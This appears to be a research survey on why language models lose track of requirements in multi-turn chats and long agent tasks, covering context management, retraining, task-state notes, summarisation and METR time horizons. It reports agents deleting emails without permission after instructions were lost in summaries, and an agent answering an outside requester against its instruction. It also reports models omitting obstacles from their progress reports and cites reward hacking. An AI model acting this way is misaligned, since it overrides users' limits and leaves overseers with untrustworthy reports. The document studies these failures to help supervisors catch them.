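| Several turns, restated at the end | 76.6% | 66.5% |
| Several turns, restated every time | 65.3% | 61.8% |

Restating all the requirements in a final message recovered about half of the loss, though some of the gain may have come from the extra attempt this gave the model. Software can't easily add this message because it doesn't know when the conversation will end. Repeating the requirements with each new message recovered only about a fifth of the loss for GPT-4o and a third for GPT-4o-mini.

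GPT-4o scored 90.9% when the list of pieces was the only message it received. It scored 76.6% when the same list came at the end of a sharded conversation, even though it had already had several chances to answer. Scattered requirements therefore explain part of the loss, but something in the earlier conversation also lowered its score.

### Rebuilding the request from the user's messages

The model's own replies are the obvious suspect. *Assistant omission* removes them from the history and keeps the user's messages, but it also throws away useful work. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), published in November, presents a more careful method called AC3. Before the model replies, AC3 takes three steps:

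1. A separate model, the analyser, reads only the user's messages and the developer's instructions. It combines them into one specification, in which later requirements replace earlier ones.
2. The analyser compares the model's earlier work with that specification and lists what is right and what is wrong.
3. The software changes the history. *Augment* adds the analysis to it. *Reset* replaces it with the specification, the work that passed the check and the user's latest message. *Rewrite* has a model write a new version of the conversation.

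In the Edinburgh booking, the first step should turn "a week later" into 19 March, and the second should catch a summary that still gives 12 March.

GPT-5-mini was tested on sharded conversations, with only the last reply regenerated. By default, Reset leaves the first turns alone and acts at most three times per conversation.

| | Math | Code | Database | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 60% | 16% | 4% | 35% |
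| AC3, default Reset | 80% | 64% | 39% | 61% |
| Assistant omission | 85% | 74% | 32% | 83% |

AC3 closed 55% to 84% of the gap between full history and assistant omission on three tasks, and scored higher than assistant omission on Database. The gains look especially large because the test used about 20 problems per task that the model had usually failed. On all 107 Database problems, GPT-5.4-mini scored 56.1% with the full history, 69.2% with assistant omission and 75.7% with Reset. It scored 94.4% when it got each problem in one message, so Reset recovered about half of the points lost with the full history.

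The Math result is weaker evidence, because the analyser may have solved the problems itself. In tests with three other models, 47% of its Math analyses contained the answer, and there was no gain on the rest.

AC3 stopped working when the analyser saw the model's earlier replies while writing the specification. With Augment, accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on Math, from 53% to 11% on Code and from 32% to 8% on Database. On Math and Code, this was worse than leaving the history unchanged. Telling the analyser to use only what the user had said didn't fix the problem. These were single runs on small problem sets, but the drops are large and suggest that a reviewer can pick up mistakes from the work it reviews.

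Faithful summaries of the conversation didn't help either. With them, the model scored 48% to 53% on the 107 Database problems, slightly below its score with the full history. None of the 340 summaries written without an instruction to look for errors pointed out a mistake by the model. If length were the main cause, a shorter history should have helped, so this result suggests context pollution.

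Tool use gave the opposite result. On tau2-bench, where an agent diagnoses customers' phone problems, every model scored 0% with assistant omission. The results of the agent's checks are stored on the assistant's side of the history, so removing that side deleted them, and the agent repeated the same checks until it ran out of steps.

AC3 avoided this collapse but did no better than keeping the full history. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 succeeded 68% to 79% of the time with the full history and 58% to 72% with the default Reset. There may have been little pollution to remove. One of the researchers read 11 failed runs by GPT-5-mini, and pollution seemed to have caused only one of the failures.

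For ordinary chats, the results depend on the judge. In real conversations, GPT-5-mini preferred AC3's replies to those generated with the full history about 84% of the time. But in a separate check comparing Reset with assistant omission, GPT-5-mini preferred Reset, while three other judges preferred omission.

### Finding the turn that went wrong

Reset discards far more than it needs to. In one test it kept only 5 of 66 passages from the model's replies, although most passages seem harmless. When the researchers removed 111 passages one at a time, the average effect on accuracy was close to zero. Sixteen of the removals changed accuracy by at least 25 points, up or down, compared with about nine expected by chance. A method that could find the few harmful passages could keep the rest.

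In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) try to do this with a method called Loci. Suppose a user wants a flight "not before 6 p.m.", but the model reads this as "before 6 p.m." Several turns later it proposes an afternoon flight, which the user rejects. The rejection shows that there was a mistake, but not which turn it happened in.

Loci has a list of all possible flights and a record of how the model interpreted each of the user's answers. After the rejection, it estimates the probability $b(x)$ that the user wants flight $x$. A flight that conflicts with only one interpretation is more likely than one that conflicts with several. The score for interpretation $i$ is the total probability of the flights it rules out:

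$$c_i = \sum_{x \text{ ruled out by } i} b(x)$$

If flights after 6 p.m. have a total probability of 0.8, the mistaken interpretation gets a score of 0.8. Loci deletes interpretations with high scores, prompts the user to confirm those with medium scores, and keeps the rest.

The main test was a game of twenty questions in which Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model, had to work out what the user was thinking of. Recovering from a wrong guess took an average of 8.1 exchanges with Loci, about 20 when interpretations were checked with the user in order from the latest, and about 42 when starting over. Across four subjects, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer exchanges than the best alternative. Llama was also poor at finding its own mistakes. Recovery took longer when Llama chose which interpretations to check than when Loci did, even though both confirmed every choice with the user. This fits the AC3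 finding that the model's earlier replies can mislead a reviewer.

Loci had a smaller advantage over starting again on hotel and restaurant bookings with artificial errors, taking 2.6 exchanges compared with 3.2. Deleting every suspect interpretation without checking took fewer exchanges than Loci's usual mix, probably because the user could easily repeat a deleted detail.

Loci needs a complete list of possible answers and assumes that the user's goal never changes. It would need adapting to handle the Edinburgh booking, where the user changes the dates and drops the hotel.

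### Training a model on its own better answers

A model usually does better when it gets the whole task in one message, so developers can use its answers from that setting to teach it how to respond after several turns. *Found in Conversation* does this in two stages. First, the model practises waiting or asking for a missing detail until it has the whole task. Then the researchers run two copies of the model on the same problem. The "teacher" gets all the pieces in one message, while the "student" gets them over several turns, with its own replies in between.

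Training adjusts the student's final answer to match the teacher's, token by token. If $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to each possible next token at position $t$, the quantity to minimise over an answer of $n$ tokens is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\text{JS}}(p_t, q_t)$$

$D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different the two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The student doesn't need a stronger model to learn from.

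| Model | Pieces in one message, before training | Several turns, before | Several turns, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 39% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 45% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85% | 59% | 79% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82% | 54% | 77% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89% | 61% | 82% |

After training, the models' school arithmetic scores reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message performance. But the smallest model scored nearly eight points lower than before when it got the pieces in one message. The others stayed within about four points of their original single-message scores.

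The two stages address different causes. Learning to wait raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 45% to 56%, which suggests that answering too early causes part of the loss. The second stage raised it to 72% when the model wrote the earlier replies itself, but only to 60% when they came from a fixed set, so practice with its own replies mattered a lot. Four methods that told the untrained models to wait, or checked whether they were ready to answer, helped much less and sometimes did harm.

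*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains the intermediate replies as well as the final answer. For each intermediate reply, the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model that sees the user's messages so far but none of the earlier replies. For the final answer, the teacher also sees the original complete instruction. The model being trained therefore learns to reply as if its earlier mistakes weren't there. Some training on complete instructions helps preserve its single-message performance.

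Across four tasks, Qwen2.5 7B's average in sharded conversations rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, while its single-message average fell from 79.3% to 78.6%. The biggest improvement was on Actions, from 17.8% to 46.8%. The average was 55.2% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 57.6% with the method from *Breaking Contextual Inertia*. Leaving out the training on intermediate replies lowered the score by 4.5 points.

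Just before the untrained model gave its last answer, Zheng and colleagues also deleted its earlier replies. Accuracy rose from 17% to 54% on Actions, 60% to 78% on Math and 38% to 43% on Database. It also rose on Code, from 74% to 80%, though that could be chance. Li, Li and colleagues found that removing replies hurt performance on Code, so whether keeping old code helps or hurts seems to depend on the model and the test.

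The results of both training methods support the view that much of the loss comes from how models handle the conversation rather than from a lack of ability. But the models are small and old, and the simulated users were cooperative. *Found in Conversation* briefly tested one model with users who gave a wrong value and corrected it later, and the model was about as accurate as it was with cooperative users. Neither study shows how well the training would work for people who change their minds about what they want.

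### Writing the task state down

A written record of the task state saves the model from working it out again at every turn. *CarryOn* (2026) has an agent keep a note of at most 128 tokens, with fields that include what is done, what is open and what comes next. For the booking after turn 5, such a note might read:

- **Done:** chose trains for two, 19 March at 10:00 and 21 March at 15:00, with table seats, £210. No hotel.
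- **Open:** the user must approve the summary.
- **Next:** take payment after approval.

A record helps only if the model acts on it. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave models office projects such as choosing a supplier and placing an order. Over 44 turns, the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and sometimes mentioned finished steps again. A run counted as a success only if the model did every requested step that was ready exactly once, did nothing else, and repeated a finished step only when told to. These are the success rates for Qwen3-235B on ten-step projects:

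| What the model had | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| Accurate checklist as well | 55% | 80% |
| A record it kept itself | 70% | not tested |
| Software telling it what to do each turn | 84% | 88% |
| Software also blocking wrong actions | 98% | 95% |

The model did worse with the accurate checklist than with its own record, which nobody had checked for errors. In one run, it noted that a step was marked as done on the checklist, then repeated the step, so having the right information in view was not enough. A model may be more likely to act on the state of a task when it has written that state down itself, though the study doesn't establish why.

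With thinking on, the differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. But on a more complicated 15-step project, the checklist raised success from 63% to 88% even with thinking on.

Software that gives instructions or blocks actions can also make things worse when it matches a user's request to the wrong step. When another model reworded the requests, the software still matched nearly 98% of them correctly, but success fell from 92% to 58% with instructions and from 100% to 78% with blocking. Even a few wrong matches can make a 44-turn run fail. In another test, where the agent had to recognise from ordinary text when something was due, showing it the record worked at least as well as blocking.

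An agent's own notes can also be wrong. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) warns that they may leave out completed steps or list work that never happened. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) therefore checks each claim that something is finished before adding it to the task state. For the booking, software could check that the ticket seller has issued a confirmation before marking the trains as paid.

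### Replacing the history with a summary

Summaries free up space, but they can drop parts of the task state. *RECAP* (2026) gives a typical instruction for the model to summarize its progress, decisions, constraints, remaining steps and important data. The software then keeps the original task, the summary and the latest step.

Summarising the conversation history can do little harm when the work is stored in files. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave models long jobs such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the software summarised the history after 160,000 tokens or 380,000. But GPT-5.3-Codex's score on research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when summaries came early. The models could reread their own files after each summary, which probably limited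 the harm.

Rules had no such protection. The program-building task had three rules against cheating, which appeared only in the first message. On average, about one was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, although the models had been explicitly told to keep constraints in their summaries. Opus 4.6 dropped far fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex.

The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. This may be because summarisers focus on what the model needs to continue, and it can continue without instructions about what not to do.

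*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. The agent deleted nothing before the conversation history was summarised. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the instruction. When the user's next message restated the instruction, unauthorised deletions fell to 13 sessions, in which the agent ignored a rule it had just received.

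In their wider tests, summaries and other ways of shortening the history kept only 17% of such instructions on average, though some of the methods were crude, such as keeping only the last five turns. Storing the user's constraints in a separate list and adding it to the summary preserved more than 90%. In a separate list, the constraints don't have to share limited space with the details of the work, as they would even in a better summary.

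Another option is to save the whole history where the model can search it. Belcak and colleagues give the example of a long series of coin tosses, where any summary that leaves out individual results will eventually fail if the model needs one of them. A searchable record would solve that problem. But when Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file, performance didn't improve on their tasks. Saving a rule also helps little if the model has lost track of it and nothing prompts the model to look it up.

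### What can a user do?

The best-supported advice is to start a new conversation and put all the requirements in one message. This avoided most of the loss in the original sharded tests. Even repeating the same request in a new conversation may help, because results vary a lot between attempts.

Laban and Hayashi suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it into one request, then starting a new conversation with that request. The mediator that Liu and colleagues built automates something similar. But a model that can see its earlier replies may copy mistakes from them into the new request, so the user should check the request against their own messages.

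Writing a clean request also works better than pasting in the old messages. On the 107 Database problems in the AC3 study, joining the pieces into one message gave 63.6%, compared with 94.4% for the original request. Part of the difference may be because the simulated user sometimes distorted details when rewording them, though real users can be unclear too.

If a task depends on a draft or on search results, a user can start again without losing that work by including the current version in the new message. Starting again had a serious drawback in the Loci tests because it discarded everything the user had said, but a careful new message avoids that loss.

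When a fresh start isn't practical, the user can ask the model to list the current requirements and decisions in each reply, with actual dates instead of phrases like "a week later". The project experiment and the reminders in Serval's ledger test suggest that this would help, as long as the user corrects any mistakes in the list. Having the model think before answering also helps with some tasks, such as keeping a running total. Important prohibitions are worth repeating before the model does something that can't be undone.

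Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated users who eventually state every requirement. Real users who start a new conversation may leave out a requirement that the old one contained.

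## What does this mean for agents that work for hours?

AI agents now do software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human engineer around 12 hours, and stronger models have come out since. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by September 2026 its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet Chen and colleagues found that month that recent models still get most short database queries wrong when the user explains them over several turns.

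These results don't contradict each other, because a day of programming and a five-turn chat are hard in different ways.

### What long tasks have that short chats lack

Long test tasks usually come with complete instructions. The research group METR tests agents mainly on software, machine learning and security tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these tasks as self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, so the agent doesn't have to guess what a user will add later. The agent also works with files, so it can see from the code how far the work has got, and a failing test can reveal a mistake from hours earlier. Many agents reason before they act, and developers have probably trained them on long tasks.

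Researchers have tested some of these differences much better than others:

| Difference | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| Complete instructions at the start | Strong. In sharded conversations, older models kept only 61% of their single-message performance on the same tasks. |
| Files that hold the work | Good. GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly as many software problems when it started a fresh context after every action. |
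| Reasoning before each action | Mixed. It removed self-conditioning in a running total but hardly helped in sharded conversations. |
| Training on long tasks | Indirect. Recent models have improved most on sharded coding problems, but other causes could explain that. |

Training is a plausible cause because reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with driving progress in coding and mathematics. To isolate the effect of training, someone would have to compare otherwise identical models, some trained on short tasks and others on long ones.

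An agent may also need fewer steps than a person for a task that takes a person a day, which leaves fewer chances for an error. METR reports that agents often write code in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly, and that they look up fewer things.

The tasks still require the agent to keep track of earlier work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

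### What a 50% time horizon promises

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $H$ is the horizon, the predicted success rate is

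$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = H$, the rate is 50%.

The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people 12 hours in much less time. A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can replace an experienced employee for 12 hours. The people METR timed were skilled but new to each task, and someone who knew the project would often be faster.

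The latest figures are also imprecise. Kwa and colleagues put o3's horizon at about 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours and Opus 4.6 about 12, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test contains few very long tasks, and Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the human completion times for those tasks are more often guesses. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

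Choices in the analysis also affect the estimated horizons. METR (2026) found that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that if the human times were all too long or all too short by the usual difference between two people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single model's estimated horizon.

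METR's 20 November 2026 update to its results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

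Agents also seem to do worse on everyday work than on benchmarks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

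One likely reason is that real requests are less complete than test tasks and harder to grade. To study the grading, METR (2025) gave an agent 18 real issues from two large open-source projects and scored its work both with the projects' own tests and by hand. Code can pass its tests and still not be good enough to use, and METR says that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

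### Half the tasks, or every task half the time?

A 50% success rate could mean that an agent always completes half the tasks, or that it has an even chance on each one. METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, lie in between. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

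If every task had been a coin toss, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks. They had the same result on about two-thirds, so most of the uncertainty in GPT-5's results came from which task it got rather than from chance differences between runs.

This affects how much a second attempt helps. The table assumes that GPT-5 has an even chance on each task in the mixed third.

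| | Even chance on every task | GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| At least one of three runs succeeds | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| All three runs succeed | 12.5% | 37.5% |

Retrying a failed task helps less than the agent's average success rate suggests, because the agent will keep failing some tasks. But if it has done a job well several times, it will probably do it well again. A company that wants an agent to prepare the same report every week should test it repeatedly on that report, because an average over many kinds of task is a poor guide to how well it will do that one.

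### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Toby Ord's half-life model is the $p^t$ formula with human time in place of steps. If an agent's half-life is $h$, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

With a half-life of 12 hours, the model predicts:

| Success rate wanted | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 99% | 10 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes |
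| 50% | 12 hours |
| 25% | 24 hours |

So an agent that can do half of 12-hour tasks might be dependable only on ten-minute ones. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. These figures are therefore predictions that nobody has checked closely.

Later data fit the simplest version of the model poorly. GPT-5's results split into tasks it always completed and tasks it never did, which wouldn't have happened if all tasks of the same length had the same failure rate. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Under a constant failure rate, AI would fail up to 15 times as often on the 30-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily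 with the logarithm of the time people took.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that success starts lower and falls more slowly than the half-life model predicts. Under that model, which assumes a constant failure rate, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks should complete 80% of tasks that take about 50 minutes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's data with benchmark forecasts, and the ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

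Naam draws a much bigger conclusion, that benchmarks badly exaggerate what agents can do. The estimated 80% horizon for the best model in September was 26.7 hours, 133 times the in-house figure, but Naam inferred that estimate from scores on a different index of AI ability, and METR didn't measure it.

An 80% horizon is also easy to distort. If a fifth of in-house tasks fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as an impossible request or a missing password, even the shortest tasks will succeed only 80% of the time, and the 80% horizon falls to almost zero. Naam discusses impossible tasks as an objection. The figure of 133 is a poor measure of the gap between benchmarks and real work, though that gap is probably large.

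None of this shows whether the failure rate rises during a single task. Zhao's analysis of METR's data showed that a mix of easy and hard tasks can hide a constant or rising rate. Self-conditioning is a reason to expect a rise, at least in models that don't reason before each step. The half-life table is still a useful warning that the tasks a model can complete dependably are much shorter than those it completes half the time.

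### Where longer tasks break agents

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks to find out where agents fail. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions needed to complete it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes at least eight actions.

The researchers added necessary steps, such as another permission check or filter, to tasks on an operating system or a database. For websites and simulated robots, they joined several separate tasks. The main charts show results for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both now old.

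On the operating system and database tasks, success held up fairly well at first and then dropped sharply. It collapsed after very few additions on website tasks and fell steeply almost at once on robot tasks. So a test on one kind of work can't show how long an agent will keep succeeding at another.

A plateau followed by a collapse doesn't look like the result of a constant failure rate, which would lower the success rate by the most percentage points at the beginning. But each addition could require one action or several, and later additions may be harder. Each longer set also kept the shorter tasks and added new ones, so the charts don't compare the same tasks at different lengths. Joining tasks gives the agent more chances to fail, even if it never loses track of them.

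Wang and colleagues then had a language model sort the failures into seven categories. It attributed 72.5% to what happened during the run and 27.5% to limits in the agent's design:

| Category | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | During the run | A command fails, but the agent continues as if it had worked. |
| Instruction | During the run | The agent has to put a block in a bowl of a different colour and chooses a matching one. |
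| Planning error | During the run | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data. |
| History error accumulation | During the run | An early table includes deleted records, which inflates every later total. |
| Memory limitation | Design | Notes about who owns some files drop out of the context window. |
| Catastrophic forgetting | Design | The user says never to touch the payments data, and a later clean-up step proposes changing it. |
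| False assumption | Design | The agent invents a name and email address to fill in a form. |

History error accumulation resembles what happened to the counter in Serval's experiment. It would be hard to tell from a finished report that the records had been deleted, because the totals would still agree with each other.

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. This trend isn't visible in the overall shares, which combine tasks of all lengths. Memory limitation, forgetting and false assumptions together make up 27.5% of failures, so the first two can't account for more than that. Planning may well be a bigger problem than memory.

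The sorting of failures into categories is also less certain than it seems. Many failures fit several categories. On 40 failed runs, two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.61, while the judge agreed with one expert at 0.84. The judge may have matched that expert's habits rather than a more objective standard.

### Losing an instruction without deleting it

An agent that works for hours often fills its context window, so its software has to summarize the history. The summary can leave out an instruction that still applies, as happened in the email deletions described in *Lost in Context Compaction*.

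Wang and colleagues distinguish this kind of loss from forgetting, where the instruction is still in the context but no longer affects what the agent does. They describe an email agent told never to answer requests from outside the organisation. After hundreds of turns of internal messages, it answered a polite request from an outsider. They present the case as an incident from a study of OpenClaw, an agent system that people use for email. However, they call another case on the same list a "conceptual illustration", so it is safer to treat this one as an example of the problem than as proof that it happened.

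A better summary can't prevent the second kind of loss, because the instruction was never missing. Repeating the instruction helps but isn't always enough, as the email test showed. Where possible, the software should enforce the rule. If the mail program blocks messages to outside addresses, it doesn't matter whether the agent remembers the instruction. Rules that require judgment, such as not upsetting a customer, are much harder to enforce this way.

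### Why a good progress report is weak evidence

An agent's progress report can look good after the agent has lost track of the task, as the wrong summary did in the Edinburgh booking, because a report can be clearly written even when the work is wrong.

An agent's report is weaker evidence of success the more often failed runs produce one that looks equally good. As a made-up example, suppose half of an agent's runs succeed, and it writes a clear, confident report after 95% of successful runs and 90% of failed ones. Given such a report, the chance that the run succeeded is 51%, up from 50%. If a test of the finished work passes after 95% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones, a pass raises the chance to 83%. Any check that failed runs usually pass is weak evidence for the same reason as the report.

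Checking individual steps has a milder version of this problem. *AgentProcessBench* contains 8,509 human-labelled steps from four sets of tasks. On tau2-bench, a customer service test, 89% of the steps in successful runs were correct, but so were 47% of the steps in failed runs. About half the runs succeeded, so finding that one random step is correct raises the chance of success from 50% to about 65%. In failed runs on BFCL, another test of tool use, 64% of the steps were correct.

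When an agent made an error, the labellers for *AgentProcessBench* also marked every later step that depended on it as wrong, until the agent corrected the error or moved on to something unrelated. One early mistake could therefore account for most of the wrong steps in a run. The paper takes the many wrong steps in failed runs as a sign that failure comes from accumulated mistakes rather than a single one, but its labels can't really show this. For a supervisor, finding the first mistake matters more than counting the later ones.

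Having another model read the transcript doesn't fully solve the problem. The 20 models tested on *AgentProcessBench* tended to approve steps too readily and had trouble telling harmless exploration from mistakes.

An agent's report can also leave out problems. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. These omissions may have nothing to do with long histories or lost task state, since a model can detect that a file is missing and still not mention it. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so it makes sense to ask an agent explicitly what went wrong or remains unfinished. The answer still needs checking, because the agent may have missed some problems.

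### What should a supervisor check?

**Someone should check the work itself.** For a program, that means running the tests and reading the changes; for a booking, comparing the ticket seller's confirmation with the user's request. If the agent wrote the tests, someone should also check that they cover the original request, since an agent that misunderstood it may test for the wrong thing. Even METR, which designs its tasks for automatic grading, has people review suspicious runs for *reward hacking*, where an agent gets a high score without properly doing the task.

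Checking an agent's work along the way can save a lot of time. Suppose an agent with a half-life of 12 hours attempts a 24-hour task, and someone checks the result only at the end. The agent succeeds in a quarter of its attempts, so it needs four on average, or 96 hours' worth of work. Now suppose someone checks after every 4 hours' worth of work and has the agent redo any part that failed. Each part succeeds 79% of the time, so the whole task takes about 30 hours' worth of work on average.

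That calculation assumes that every check catches every mistake, the software can restore the last good version, and a new attempt has the same chance of succeeding as the first. GPT-5's results suggest that the last assumption is often false, so a person should probably step in after two or three failures on the same part. Checks are most useful before actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and at points where much of the later work depends on one result. In a data analysis, a check on the first table would catch the deleted records before their loss affected every total.

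Finally, the agent should be tested on work as long as the real job, in the same setting. If the job will fill the context window, the test should too, because a shorter one won't reveal which instructions disappear when the software summarises the history. One successful trial isn't enough, since even after 20 successes in a row, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The trials should also cover the different kinds of request the agent will get, because 20 runs of one easy task reveal little about the tasks it always fails.
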